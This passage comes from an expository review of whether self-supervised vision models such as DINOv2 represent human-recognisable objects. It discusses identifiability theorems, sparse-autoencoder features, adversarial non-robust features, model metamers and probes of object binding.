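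A picture of a dog and a cat might be described by each animal's position, size and brightness. The front of the dog can then change in three independent ways, and so can the rear. The whole dog can also change in only three ways, fewer than 3 + 3, so the two halves belong together. The dog and the cat together can change in six ways, which equals 3 + 3, so they count as separate objects. This test does not depend on how often things appear together, so a coffee cup and a table are separate objects even though a cup makes a table more likely.

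The theorem applies to a model that converts pictures into slots without losing information, using no more numbers than it takes to describe the scene. If each pixel also depends on at most one slot when the model maps slots back to pixels, then each slot must describe exactly one real object. The proof works by counting how many numbers each slot can hold. Suppose the model used slot 1 for the fronts of a dog and a cat, and slot 2 for their rears. The dog's front depends on three numbers and the cat's on another three, so slot 1 would need six numbers, but it has only three. Moving some of that information into slot 2 would make some pixels depend on both slots, which the condition on pixels doesn't allow.

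The same condition blocks the rotation that Locatello and colleagues used. If a model blended the dog's position with the cat's size and spread the blends over two slots, the dog's pixels would depend on both slots, which the condition forbids. But it still allows a model to blend the dog's position with the dog's own size, because both are in one slot. So even where the theorem applies, an interpreter could find the dog's slot without finding a direction in it that represents size.

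### Whether photographs meet the conditions

Brady and colleagues acknowledge that reflections and translucent materials break the first condition, since two objects can affect one pixel. Pixels at the border where one object partly hides another also break it. A shop window that shows both the goods inside and the photographer's reflection violates the condition over most of its area. X-rays violate it more completely, because the beam may pass through rib, lung and heart on its way to a single pixel.

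Sunlight is also a problem because it affects almost every pixel in an outdoor photograph, so it cannot have a slot of its own. Giving each object its own lighting values would not help, because those values would have to agree across objects, and the theorem assumes that every combination of values is possible. Scenes with a few matte objects set well apart under fixed lighting come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but they resemble laboratory scenes more than most photographs.

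Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) called the earlier conditions overly restrictive and, in *Interaction Asymmetry*, loosened them to let objects interact, as when a cylinder is reflected in a cube. Their new requirement is that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. In one version, two objects can affect the same pixel if their effects simply add up. Their proofs extend to one more level of complexity. The tests used computer-made scenes of simple shapes, so they don't show how closely photographs meet the requirement.

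The 2023 theorem also does not describe models like DINO, which has no slots and no reverse map, and whose training discourages it from keeping colour. A small version represents an image with 75,264 numbers (384 for each of 196 patches), probably far more than the scene's objects require. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) explains why the missing reverse map matters. Designers can build the required structure into a decoder, which turns internal numbers into pictures, because the structure takes the same simple form whatever the data. For an encoder such as DINO, which only turns pictures into numbers, imposing the structure directly is generally infeasible because it depends on the shape of the whole set of possible images, including kinds the model has never seen.

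An encoder may still learn about objects from enough data. In the 2025 experiments, encoders trained from scratch on realistic synthetic images generally did badly on new combinations of familiar things, and they needed pretraining on larger datasets to improve. A penguin in a desert would be a new combination for a model that had seen penguins only in snow. These results fit the view that objectness is a product of photographs and training, because they tie an encoder's success to the range of its training images.

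### What an interpreter should expect

Someone who accepts this view would expect object features only in models trained on images that resemble ordinary photographs. Before searching a model for a "wheel" feature, they would find out what images it learned from. They would also test any feature's label on images of the object outside its usual settings. A feature that fires on penguins in snow may represent penguins or dark shapes on a white background, and pictures of penguins in deserts would help distinguish the two.

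For models trained on web photographs, this advice differs little from what a believer in natural abstractions would give. The two views differ more for a model trained only on, say, microscope slides. The believer would expect features for cells, which are bounded and often move as wholes, and would blame the search method if none turned up. The sceptic would take seriously that the model might have no such features, and would catalogue whatever features it does have without assuming that they represent objects.

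One result counts against a strict form of the sceptic's advice. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) applied DINOv2 to radiology scans. Roughly 100 million of that model's training images resembled ImageNet, and it had probably seen few or no medical images. When the researchers displayed the three main directions of variation in its output as colours, corresponding parts of scans of the same type had the same colours. Some useful structure therefore transfers well beyond photographs. But the researchers note that matching parts is easier in scans than in photographs, because scans differ less from one another. The model could be matching brightness, texture and position in the frame without representing organs as objects, so an interpreter would still need to check each label on scans before relying on it.

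## The case that human-like and non-human features sit side by side

People who hold a third view accept that vision models represent objects, and they may also accept that different models share those representations and that people can name them. But they reject step 5 of the case for objects, the claim that reading the named features tells researchers most of what a model represents. A model could have a feature that reliably detects dogs alongside thousands of features that match no human concept.

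This view depends on separating the claim that some of a model's features are human-like from the claim that human-like features account for most of the model. One well-tested dog feature is enough to establish the first claim. Establishing the second also requires measuring the rest of the model, because a researcher who looks for 100 familiar things and finds them all still doesn't know whether the model has 120 features or 30,000.

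### A dictionary of DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2. When they coloured each patch by the three main directions of variation within its image, the colours traced the shapes of objects, so the model has emergent objectness. The version of DINOv2 they used turns an image into 261 embeddings of 768 numbers each. Of these, 256 belong to patches, one is the class token, and four are register tokens. The class and register tokens have no place in the image. Designers add register tokens so that the model can store information about the whole picture.

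The dictionary has 32,000 features, and about eight are active in a typical embedding. Sparse autoencoders often learn different features each time they are trained, which makes a catalogue of features hard to trust. To reduce this problem, the team required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings, which were represented by 128,000 cluster centres from 1.4 million ImageNet pictures.

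The rebuilt embeddings capture more than 88% of the variation in the originals, so less than 12% lies outside the dictionary. This remainder could be noise, or it could include features too rare to be among the dictionary's 32,000. Even a small remainder could matter, because a small variation in an embedding can have a large effect on an output. The 88% figure measures only how well the dictionary rebuilds embeddings, so a dictionary of 32,000 features that people can't understand could score just as well.

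To find out which features matter for a task, the team trained linear probes on the embeddings. A feature's importance for a class is its average activation multiplied by the dot product of its direction and the probe's weights for that class. For example, a feature with an average activation of 0.5 and a dot product of 2 adds 1 to the class score on average, while one with an average activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.1 adds only 0.3.

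### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

For many ImageNet classes, such as rabbit, fox and cat, the most important features include one that fires on the animal and one that fires everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call the second an "Elsewhere" feature. In a photograph of a rabbit on a fenced lawn, it would be active on the grass and the fence but not on the rabbit.

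This feature sounds like a background detector, so the team ran a masking test. They hid random parts of an image, recorded the feature's activation, and repeated this 8,000 times for each explanation. For every spot in the image, they averaged the activation over the trials in which that spot was visible. The spots that mattered most were on the animal, where the feature does not fire. If the animal is removed, the feature stops firing on the grass. Its activity on a patch of grass therefore means something like "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here".

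Attention makes this possible by carrying information from the rabbit's patches to the others. Elsewhere features are also useful to a classifier that uses the average of all the patches along with the class token. If the rabbit covers 26 of the 256 patches, a feature with strength 1 on the rabbit averages only 0.1 across the image, while an Elsewhere feature with the same strength on the other 230 patches averages 0.9. Elsewhere features therefore rank high partly because they cover more of the image, and they might rank differently for a classifier that used only the class token.

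Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a form of learned negation. The masking test shows that the features depend on the object, but the "not here" part could have another explanation. The model might spread a "rabbit present" signal over every patch, including the rabbit's own. Since the autoencoder uses only about eight features per embedding, it might include that signal in the features for fur and ears on the rabbit, and use a separate feature for it only on the grass. In that case, the negation would come from the dictionary and not from DINOv2. Training dictionaries with different limits on the number of active features would help settle this.

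### Whether an Elsewhere feature is alien

Anyone who understands "rabbit" and "not" can understand the content of an Elsewhere feature, such as "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here". That description also relies on the notion of an object, so a believer in natural abstractions could count these features as support. But the model stores this information in an unfamiliar place. Its embedding of a patch of grass contains the fact that a rabbit is sitting nearby, which a person who saw only that patch through a cardboard tube could not tell.

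People are also unlikely to find the right description by the usual method of looking at where a feature fires. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand from DINOv2, CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and a model trained with labels. Their "Background" category covers features that fire on everything except the main object. They chose categories by looking at the patches and images where each feature was most active, so some "Background" features could be Elsewhere features. The label would then be right about where the feature fires but wrong about what it depends on. Someone relying on it would expect the feature to change if the lawn were repainted but not if the rabbit were removed, when the reverse is closer to the truth.

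How alien a feature seems depends partly on how much work people have put into describing it. High-low frequency detectors confused Olah and colleagues at first but later seemed simple. Defenders of step 5 can say the same of Elsewhere features, which took a masking test to understand but can now be described in one sentence.

Applying the masking test to ten pictures for each of 32,000 features could take up to 2.56 billion runs of the model, and people would still have to interpret the results. The third view would hold if a large share of the model's features took this much effort to describe, even if people could eventually describe them all.

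### Borders, depth and register tokens

The features that matter for segmentation, which divides an image into labelled regions, are easier to recognise. All of the top 50 fire along boundaries, such as animal ears, the edges of towers and sea urchin spines. Their directions are also unusually similar to one another.

To study depth, the team altered images in five ways, such as blurring away shadows or warping the perspective, and recorded how the most relevant features responded. The features fell into three groups, which depend on converging lines, on shadows and gradual changes in light, and on transitions between fine and smooth texture. People and animals use similar cues to judge distance. However, many features respond to a mixture of cues. A feature that depends partly on converging lines and partly on shadows has no everyday name, although each of those cues has one.

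Later work also suggests that DINOv2 stores this kind of information compactly in its earlier layers. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) reports that, up to layer 11, a linear probe restricted to eight dimensions recovers geometric information nearly as well as a probe on the whole embedding. The restricted probe falls behind from about layer 12.

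In DINOv2, hundreds of features fire only on register tokens, while just one fires only on the class token. The register features respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style and wide-angle distortion. A photographer could name many of them, but they don't describe objects, and someone drawn to the model by its objectness who examined only the patches would miss them. Three other features are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the image.

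Fel and colleagues found most of these families by ranking features by their importance for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. People chose those tasks for their usefulness, so the ranking probably favours features that make sense to people. The results are good evidence that object features coexist with less familiar ones, but poor evidence about how many of the 32,000 features are familiar, because they do not sample the lower-ranked features.

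### Concepts as regions instead of directions

Several findings by Fel and colleagues fit poorly with the idea that an embedding is a sum of a few nearly independent directions. Some features come in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, and others cluster together. The researchers therefore propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, named after a way of adding shapes. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a region around typical or extreme examples, which they call archetypes.

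Under this hypothesis, an embedding is a sum of a few mixtures:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, where every zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i

Each i is a group of archetypes, such as animals or colours, aᵢⱼ is one archetype in the group, and zᵢⱼ is its weight. Suppose the animal archetypes are rabbit at (4, 0) and cat at (0, 4), and the colour brown is at (1, 1). A typical brown rabbit is at (4, 0) + (1, 1) = (5, 1). A brown animal that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter cat is at (3, 1) + (1, 1) = (4, 2).

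The idea comes partly from the psychology of concepts and partly from how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, so its output always lies within the shape those values span. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads. Fel and colleagues prove that attention produces sums of this form, but their proof does not cover the small network in a transformer layer that processes each patch separately.

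If the hypothesis is right, methods that look for single directions would need to change in three ways. The first is in steering, where researchers push an embedding along a feature's direction to strengthen a concept. If a direction represents "rabbit", pushing further along it should always strengthen that concept. If "rabbit" is an archetype instead, its weight cannot exceed one. Doubling the rabbit part of the example gives (9, 1), which no mixture of these archetypes can produce. Researchers should therefore steer towards the archetype and stop when they reach it.

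Researchers would also measure how close an embedding is to an archetype instead of how far it extends in some direction. A linear probe might still detect rabbits, because a flat boundary can separate one corner of a region from the rest, but a higher probe score would not always mean a better example of a rabbit.

The last change most complicates interpreting a model from one layer, because the same embeddings can be divided into concepts in more than one way. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, and also of three line segments. One interpreter could see two categories with three types each, and another could see three sliding scales. They could not tell from the embeddings alone which of them is right. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to recover how the model built the shape. Completeness would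 also become harder to measure, since 32,000 directions need not correspond to 32,000 concepts.

The evidence so far is suggestive. A simple version of the method, using only about ten archetypes per image, rebuilds embeddings as accurately as the sparse autoencoder. But the method has an advantage in this comparison because it fits new archetypes to each image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. The team calls its results preliminary and accepts that other structures could produce the same patterns.

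### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some features are strange mainly because of where they fire, but an older line of research points to features that people may not be able to see at all. It began with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations exploit real patterns in the data.

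"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as useful if it correlates on average with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1, so that E[y · f(x)] > 0. A useful feature is non-robust if a tiny, well-chosen change to the image can destroy that correlation. Floppy ears are probably a robust sign of a dog, because removing them takes a visible change. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels could predict "dog" nearly as well, but a change that nobody can see could reverse the pattern.

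To show that such patterns carry real information, the team imperceptibly altered each photograph in a dataset until a trained network assigned it to a chosen class, then gave it that class's label. A photograph that still looked like a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version, they picked each new label at random. In a harsher version, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

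| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images with consistently wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. In the harsher version, a network that learned only from what people can see would score lower than that. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned about classes such as cats from the changes people can't see.

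This challenges step 5 more directly than anything in the DINOv2 dictionary. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that, as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also argued that separately trained models learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one model often works on another. If so, step 3 could be true while step 4 fails, because models would share features that people cannot name.

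This less clearly applies to models trained without labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested non-robust features on three kinds of self-supervised training and found that they lost most of their usefulness, while robust features remained nearly as useful as natural images. These invisible patterns may therefore be mostly shortcuts for predicting labels. That would be good news for anyone interpreting DINOv2, although it would not rule out other unfamiliar features.

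A more recent explanation, from Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, does not rely on invisible features. It attributes adversarial examples to interference between ordinary features whose directions overlap. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the apparent activation of "cat". The change looks like noise because it combines small amounts of many unrelated features.

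In small artificial networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made the networks easier to fool. Training on adversarial examples also reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on photographs, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the network's activity more accurately after adversarial training, as expected if that training reduced superposition. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether it makes real networks easier to fool.

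If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a complete list of a model's features would include many that mean nothing to people. Under Gorton and Lewis's explanation, every feature could be readable, and the difficulty would lie in how the features interfere. The experiments with mislabelled images do not settle which explanation is right, because the altered pixels could carry useful combinations of ordinary features. Both could be partly true.

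### Different images with the same activity inside

Another test identifies differences between images that barely affect a model's activity. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity as a natural photograph at a chosen stage of a network. The resulting image, called a model metamer, also produces nearly the same activity as the photograph at later stages. If the network were insensitive only to differences that people also ignore, people should still recognise what the metamer shows.

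Participants sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early stages, but their performance fell to near chance at the latest stages, where many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten networks in the main tests of vision. Four self-supervised networks gave similar results, so training with labels is not the whole cause. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

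Metamers show that a feature label can be correct for photographs and still be incomplete. If a photograph of a dog and an image that looks like noise produce the same activity at some layer, every feature in that layer has the same value for both. A feature correctly labelled "dog's ear" on photographs will therefore also fire on the noise, which contains no ear. The label may still work for anyone who uses the model only on photographs, since nobody is likely to photograph such noise.

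Feather and colleagues also found that when people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Each network therefore seems to ignore some information that other networks do not. This differs from the problem Ilyas and colleagues described, in which networks share features that people lack.

If the oddities are peculiar to each network, matching several networks at once should remove them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of three or four networks. Late-stage metamers for single networks were unrecognisable. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable ones, but groups of vision transformers did not. Even transformers trained to resist adversarial examples produced images that looked natural but were hard to recognise. Agreement between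 transformers therefore did not bring the images closer to what people see, although the study scored recognition with other networks and image measures instead of human participants, and all its models had trained with labels.

The search method also affects which images researchers find that a network treats as alike. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) introduces a method for finding images that leave a response unchanged but differ as much as possible from the original at a chosen layer. These images lie much further from the original than metamers do, so metamers may reveal only part of what a network ignores. In the same comparison, metamers from a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples remained easy for other networks to recognise at every depth tested. Neither Feather and colleagues nor Lukas and colleagues tested DINOv2, so we can only guess how its metamers would look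 to people.

### Measuring how much the familiar features cover

Counting is the simplest way to test completeness. If people could describe 180 of 200 randomly chosen features, about 90% of the dictionary would be describable, give or take 4 percentage points. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* comes closer to such a count than the work of Fel and colleagues, because it covers 200 features from every layer rather than only the most important ones for a task. Its categories include colours, textures, objects and positions, along with "Polysemantic" for features that respond to several unrelated things and "Uninterpretable" for features with no visible pattern.

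In the supervised model, people found features in the early and late layers easier to interpret than those in the middle. Some middle-layer features responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tests the separate question of how reliably people can name features, using several current models.

Human vocabulary can also contain distinctions that a model represents poorly. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) screened DINOv2's class token for 15 attributes, and only three passed: whether something is alive, its real size, and whether a place is navigable. The token represents categories well but is weak on attributes that people mention in captions. Other attributes may be present in the patch embeddings, which the screen did not cover.

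Counting features gives a rare one the same weight as one that drives thousands of decisions, so the residual replacement study also measured influence. It kept a selected set of features, replaced the others with their median values, and checked how much of the score for an image's class remained. If the score is 10 with every feature and 2 with none, a set that gives 8.8 has a faithfulness of (8.8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 85%. Across sets of different sizes, the selected features had an average faithfulness of 94.1% for the supervised model, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with about 27% to 30% for random sets.

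These figures are little evidence for step 5 because the researchers selected features for their influence, whether or not anyone could name them. The sets could also include the autoencoder's error, the part of the activity that no feature explains. The study's other test, which removed the selected features and measured how much of the score was lost, is even less informative for DINOv2. Removing them eliminated 99.8% of the score by this measure, but removing random features eliminated 90.1%.

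A direct test of step 5 would keep only the features that people had described accurately and replace everything else, including the autoencoder's error. If the model kept most of its score, those features would cover most of what it uses for that task. Researchers would have to repeat the test for depth, segmentation and other tasks, because the features that matter for one often matter little for another.

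## Whether models represent whole objects or only similar patches near each other

Step 1 of the inference is that models trained without labels represent objects. People on all sides accept some version of this claim, but much of the evidence so far has a simpler explanation. Two patches on the same object usually look alike and lie close together, so a model that used only similarity and distance would group most patches correctly without representing objects.

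We can distinguish a model that represents whole objects from one that represents only similar patches near each other by testing cases where similarity and distance are misleading. Patches on two sheep standing side by side are similar and close together despite belonging to different animals, while the two ends of a bus can look different and are far apart. Researchers have studied both kinds of case by measuring the binding signal, the information in two patch embeddings about whether the patches lie on the same object.

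### Decoding which patches belong together

Li and colleagues read this signal with a probe that multiplies the entries of two patch embeddings, x and y, to estimate the probability that the patches lie on one object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

W is a square table of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. W is symmetric, so the order of the patches doesn't matter. Researchers call this a quadratic probe.

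Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for every patch on the left sheep and −1 for every patch on the right sheep. A quadratic probe can multiply the numbers for two patches, which gives +1 if the patches are on the same sheep and −1 if they aren't. A linear probe can only add them, which gives +2 or −2 for patches on the same sheep and 0 for patches on different sheep, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe did better than the linear one from the middle layers onwards.

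The team used ADE20K, a collection of everyday scene photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They picked 64 random patches in each image and trained the probe on pairs of these patches. Most pairs lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Model | What it learned from | Best accuracy | Gain over 72.6% | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
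|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images alone | 90.2% | 17.6 points | 0.78 |
| Supervised transformer | Images with category labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points | 0.39 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 82.9% | 10.3 points | 0.65 |
| MAE | Images alone | 76.3% | 3.7 points | 0.13 |

MAE (masked autoencoder) learns by rebuilding the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. The probe on MAE made only about 14% fewer errors than always answering "different", while the probe on DINOv2-Large made 64% fewer. Li and colleagues also tried a single threshold on the distance between two embeddings, which scored 77.2%, slightly more than the best probe on MAE.

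These figures depend heavily on which pairs the probe was given. Random pairs mostly combine different kinds of things, such as a dog and a lawn or a table and a wall. Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, reconstructed the sampling procedure and found that only 1.0% of pairs came from two objects of the same category, so a probe could get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

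They also used this kind of sampling on PASCAL VOC images to test how well category alone predicts whether two patches belong to the same object. Checking only whether the patches had the same category gave an AUC of 0.948, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen same-object pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-object pair, and guessing gives 0.5. An accuracy of 90.2% on mixed pairs is therefore good evidence that DINOv2 separates sheep from grass, but weak evidence that it separates one sheep from another.

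Li and colleagues compared their quadratic probe with one that assigned each patch to a category and then checked whether the categories matched. The quadratic probe did better, which they interpret as a sign that the model encodes individual objects as well as categories. But sorting patches into categories discards a lot of other information, some of which could help with ordinary pairs of patches too.

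### Identical objects in one image

To test more directly whether models distinguish individual objects, Li and colleagues built an image containing two identical red cars, a red car of a different make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches by surface appearance, so parts of the boat matched parts of the cars. In the middle layers, it separated the individual objects. In the later layers, it increasingly grouped all three red cars as one object.

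Position probably explains part of this. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches have the same pixels and the same position code, attention gives them the same output. So only the position code can start to separate matching patches on identical cars. When the team trained probes to recover each patch's coordinates, the errors rose markedly at layer 21 of 24. If the late layers discard precise positions, they also lose the information that distinguishes the cars.

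This explanation raises a doubt about the middle layers, because a signal for location alone would separate the two cars just as well. In a related test with four identical cars, Li and colleagues subtracted the embeddings of one car's patches from those of the matching patches on each of the others. The differences formed three clearly separate clusters, one for each of the other cars. They see this as a compact code for object identity. But every patch on the second car is displaced from its counterpart on the first by the same amount, so a code for position could plausibly produce the same clusters.

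Sabri and colleagues designed a test in which neither category nor distance helps to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. For example, among pairs of zebra patches three rows and one column apart, as many lie on two different zebras as on the same one. Across eight models, the similarity of patch embeddings barely separated the two kinds of pair, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.63. Comparisons based on queries, keys or attention weights did better in the best heads, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.81 depending on the model.

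To find out how these heads separate individuals, the team calculated an "attention address" for each patch. This is the average position of the patches it attends to, weighted by attention:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the share of patch i's attention that goes to patch j, and pⱼ is the position of patch j. If half of a patch's attention goes to column 3 and half to column 7 of the same row, its address is column 5 of that row.

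In one DINOv2 attention head, patches on the same object tend to share an address even when they look different. For pairs such as a head and a torso, the addresses predicted whether both parts belonged to the same person with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for embedding similarity. A tendency to attend to nearby patches does not fully explain this, because on a separate set of images the real addresses scored 0.870, while addresses calculated from distance alone scored 0.518.

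The same head distinguished identical copies of a zebra. When the team moved one copy, its address moved by an average of 4.7 patches, while the address of the stationary copy moved by about one. This result and the red-car result can both be true, even though the head is in layer 10 of 12 and the individual cars merged in the late layers. Li and colleagues applied their probe to whole embeddings, while Sabri and colleagues looked inside selected attention heads, so the cars may merge in the whole embeddings but remain separate in a few heads.

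### Whether the model uses the signal

To test whether the model relies on the signal, Li and colleagues disrupted it at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They took the part of each embedding that their probe uses, shuffled it among the image's patches, and retrained simple segmentation tools on the result. They scored the tools by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

Shuffling lowered the score for category regions from 44.1% to 39.2% and the score for individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%. It also raised the DINO training loss from 0.618 to 0.675, so the model became worse at the task it had learned. In the opposite test, the team used hand-drawn masks to give every patch the average signal of its true object. This raised the score for individual objects to 37.0% but slightly lowered the score for category regions, to 43.6%.

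These changes suggest that the signal is useful, but shuffling may also have scrambled category or position information in the same part of the embedding. A comparison with an equally large but unrelated part would have helped rule this out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a clean split between binding and other features is a simplifying assumption, and that they have not shown that binding causes better performance. The signal also correlated only modestly with attention in the next layer, at 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers.

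Sabri and colleagues made a narrower change, replacing only the part of a patch's query that determines which region of the image the patch attends to. For a patch on person A, they substituted the corresponding part from a patch on person B, then measured the first patch's attention to B minus its attention to A. This difference went from −0.50 to +0.22, while random changes of the same size, used as a control, left it at −0.49.

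This shows that they had found something that controls where the head attends. But later heads still attended more to person A, so the rest of the network still grouped the patch with person A. A model that stored each object as a single unit might have responded more consistently, although the later heads could also have got the original grouping from other heads.

### How the signal weakens with distance

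Average accuracy can hide failures on distant patches, since two patches picked at random from one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe but analysed same-object pairs by distance. The probability that the probe assigned them to one object followed a falling curve:

P(same object | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

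The distance d is in patches, and λ sets how quickly the signal fades. The floor c is the probability that remains at long distances, and a is the extra amount at zero distance. For DINOv3 on COCO, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43. Singal does not report a, but 0.34 roughly reproduces the reported probability of 0.69 for the nearest pairs if those pairs are about 1.5 patches apart. For two patches 11 patches apart, the formula then gives:

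0.34 × exp(−11/5.5) + 0.43 = 0.34 × 0.135 + 0.43 ≈ 0.48

Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe with no information would output about 0.5. At a distance of 11 patches, the score for same-object pairs is slightly below that, which favours the wrong answer. Some signal could still remain, because equally distant patches on different objects might score even lower, but the same-object score alone doesn't show whether they do.

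The probe also does worse on large objects, mainly because they contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. On ADE20K, its accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects covering 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects covering 64 or more. When Singal held distance roughly constant, size made little difference. In DINOv3, pairs 6 to 10 patches apart scored between 0.60 and 0.62 whether the object was small or large.

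Singal concedes that some decay is expected, because features change gradually across an image and any probe that relies on similar features will link nearby patches more strongly. The amount of decay also depends on the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across three types of probe, so λ is not a fixed limit on how far the model can bind. Singal puts more weight on the floor and on errors involving objects of the same class than on the local decay.

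Those errors are a more serious problem for the view that the signal represents individual objects. When two patches lay on different objects, the probe's accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points lower if the objects shared a class. Matching the pairs for distance or object size barely changed this gap. The gap was only 5 to 6 points for a simple threshold on embedding similarity, so the trained probe must use something beyond raw similarity, but much of what it adds seems to concern class. On COCO, the gap rose to 27.8 points for objects covering fewer than 24 patches, so the confusion also affects objects small enough for binding to be strong.

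Other results better fit the idea that the signal follows objects. The probe linked a part, such as a mug's handle, to the rest of the mug as often as it linked two patches within the whole. It also did no worse on partly hidden objects than on fully visible ones after Singal matched them for size. So the signal doesn't stop at every visible edge, though it fades with distance.

### Comparing models with people

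People also find distant parts of an object harder to group. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) asked 72 students to judge whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. One dot was always in the centre, on an object that overlapped another. The second was either near or far, on the same object or a different one. The team matched the distances across the two cases, so participants could not guess the answer from distance.

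The students were right 90% of the time, and they responded faster when both dots were on one object. When dots on the same object were farther apart, the students responded more slowly, but their accuracy hardly changed, at 92% for near dots and 90% for far ones. A decline in performance with distance is therefore compatible with seeing whole objects. However, people still group the distant parts correctly, while Singal's probe often fails to.

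The team then trained a small network on about 30,000 pairs of dots from other images to make the same judgement from a model's last-layer embeddings of the two patches. It scored 91.9% with DINOv3 and 89.0% with DINOv2. Since distance could not help, this is better evidence of object grouping than accuracy on random pairs. But the team did not match the pairs by category, so the network could often have used category to tell two objects apart, such as a rider and a horse.

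Reaction times allow a finer comparison because they show which correct judgements people found difficult. People tend to slow down when, for example, the dots lie on parts with different textures or the image contains several objects of one category. Adeli and colleagues trained another small network to predict the average reaction time for each pair of dots from a model's embeddings. Separately, they measured the model's object structure by checking whether the patches most similar to the central patch lay on the same object.

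Models with clearer object structure predicted reaction times better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 across nine models. Spearman's measure compares two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With nine models, a correlation of 0.95 means the squared differences add up to 6, the same total as if three separate pairs of neighbouring models had swapped places. The two rankings are therefore almost the same.

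However, four of the nine models belong to the DINO family or learned from one of its members, so the nine results aren't independent. The 0.95 measures how well object structure ranks the models, not how well any of them predicts people's reaction times. DINOv3's predictions correlated with those times at only 0.35. The averages from two halves of the participants correlated at just 0.42, so DINOv3 reached 83% of the ceiling set by noise in the human data, compared with 59% for two supervised transformers.

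Adeli and colleagues also changed the object structure directly. They retrained the last block of four supervised models so that their Gram matrices, which are tables of the similarities between every pair of patches in an image, resembled DINOv3's. The models continued to learn ImageNet categories during this retraining. Accuracy on the dot task rose by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. For the two transformers, the reaction-time score rose from 59% of the ceiling to 72% in one and 70% in the other.

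As a control, the team trained the two transformers to match DINOv3's class token instead, and the reaction-time scores stayed at 59% and 58%. The improvement therefore depends on matching the relations between patches, not just any part of DINOv3. But a Gram matrix also records similarities due to shared category, texture or position, so the experiment shows that patch similarities help predict people's reaction times, but not that they represent individual objects.

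### Why the studies rank models differently

MAE comes last in the study by Li and colleagues, well behind a supervised model. Yet it scored 80.7% in the dot task, ahead of the original DINO (76.5%) and two supervised transformers (72.2% and 70.6%). Two studies of similar objects help explain the reversal.

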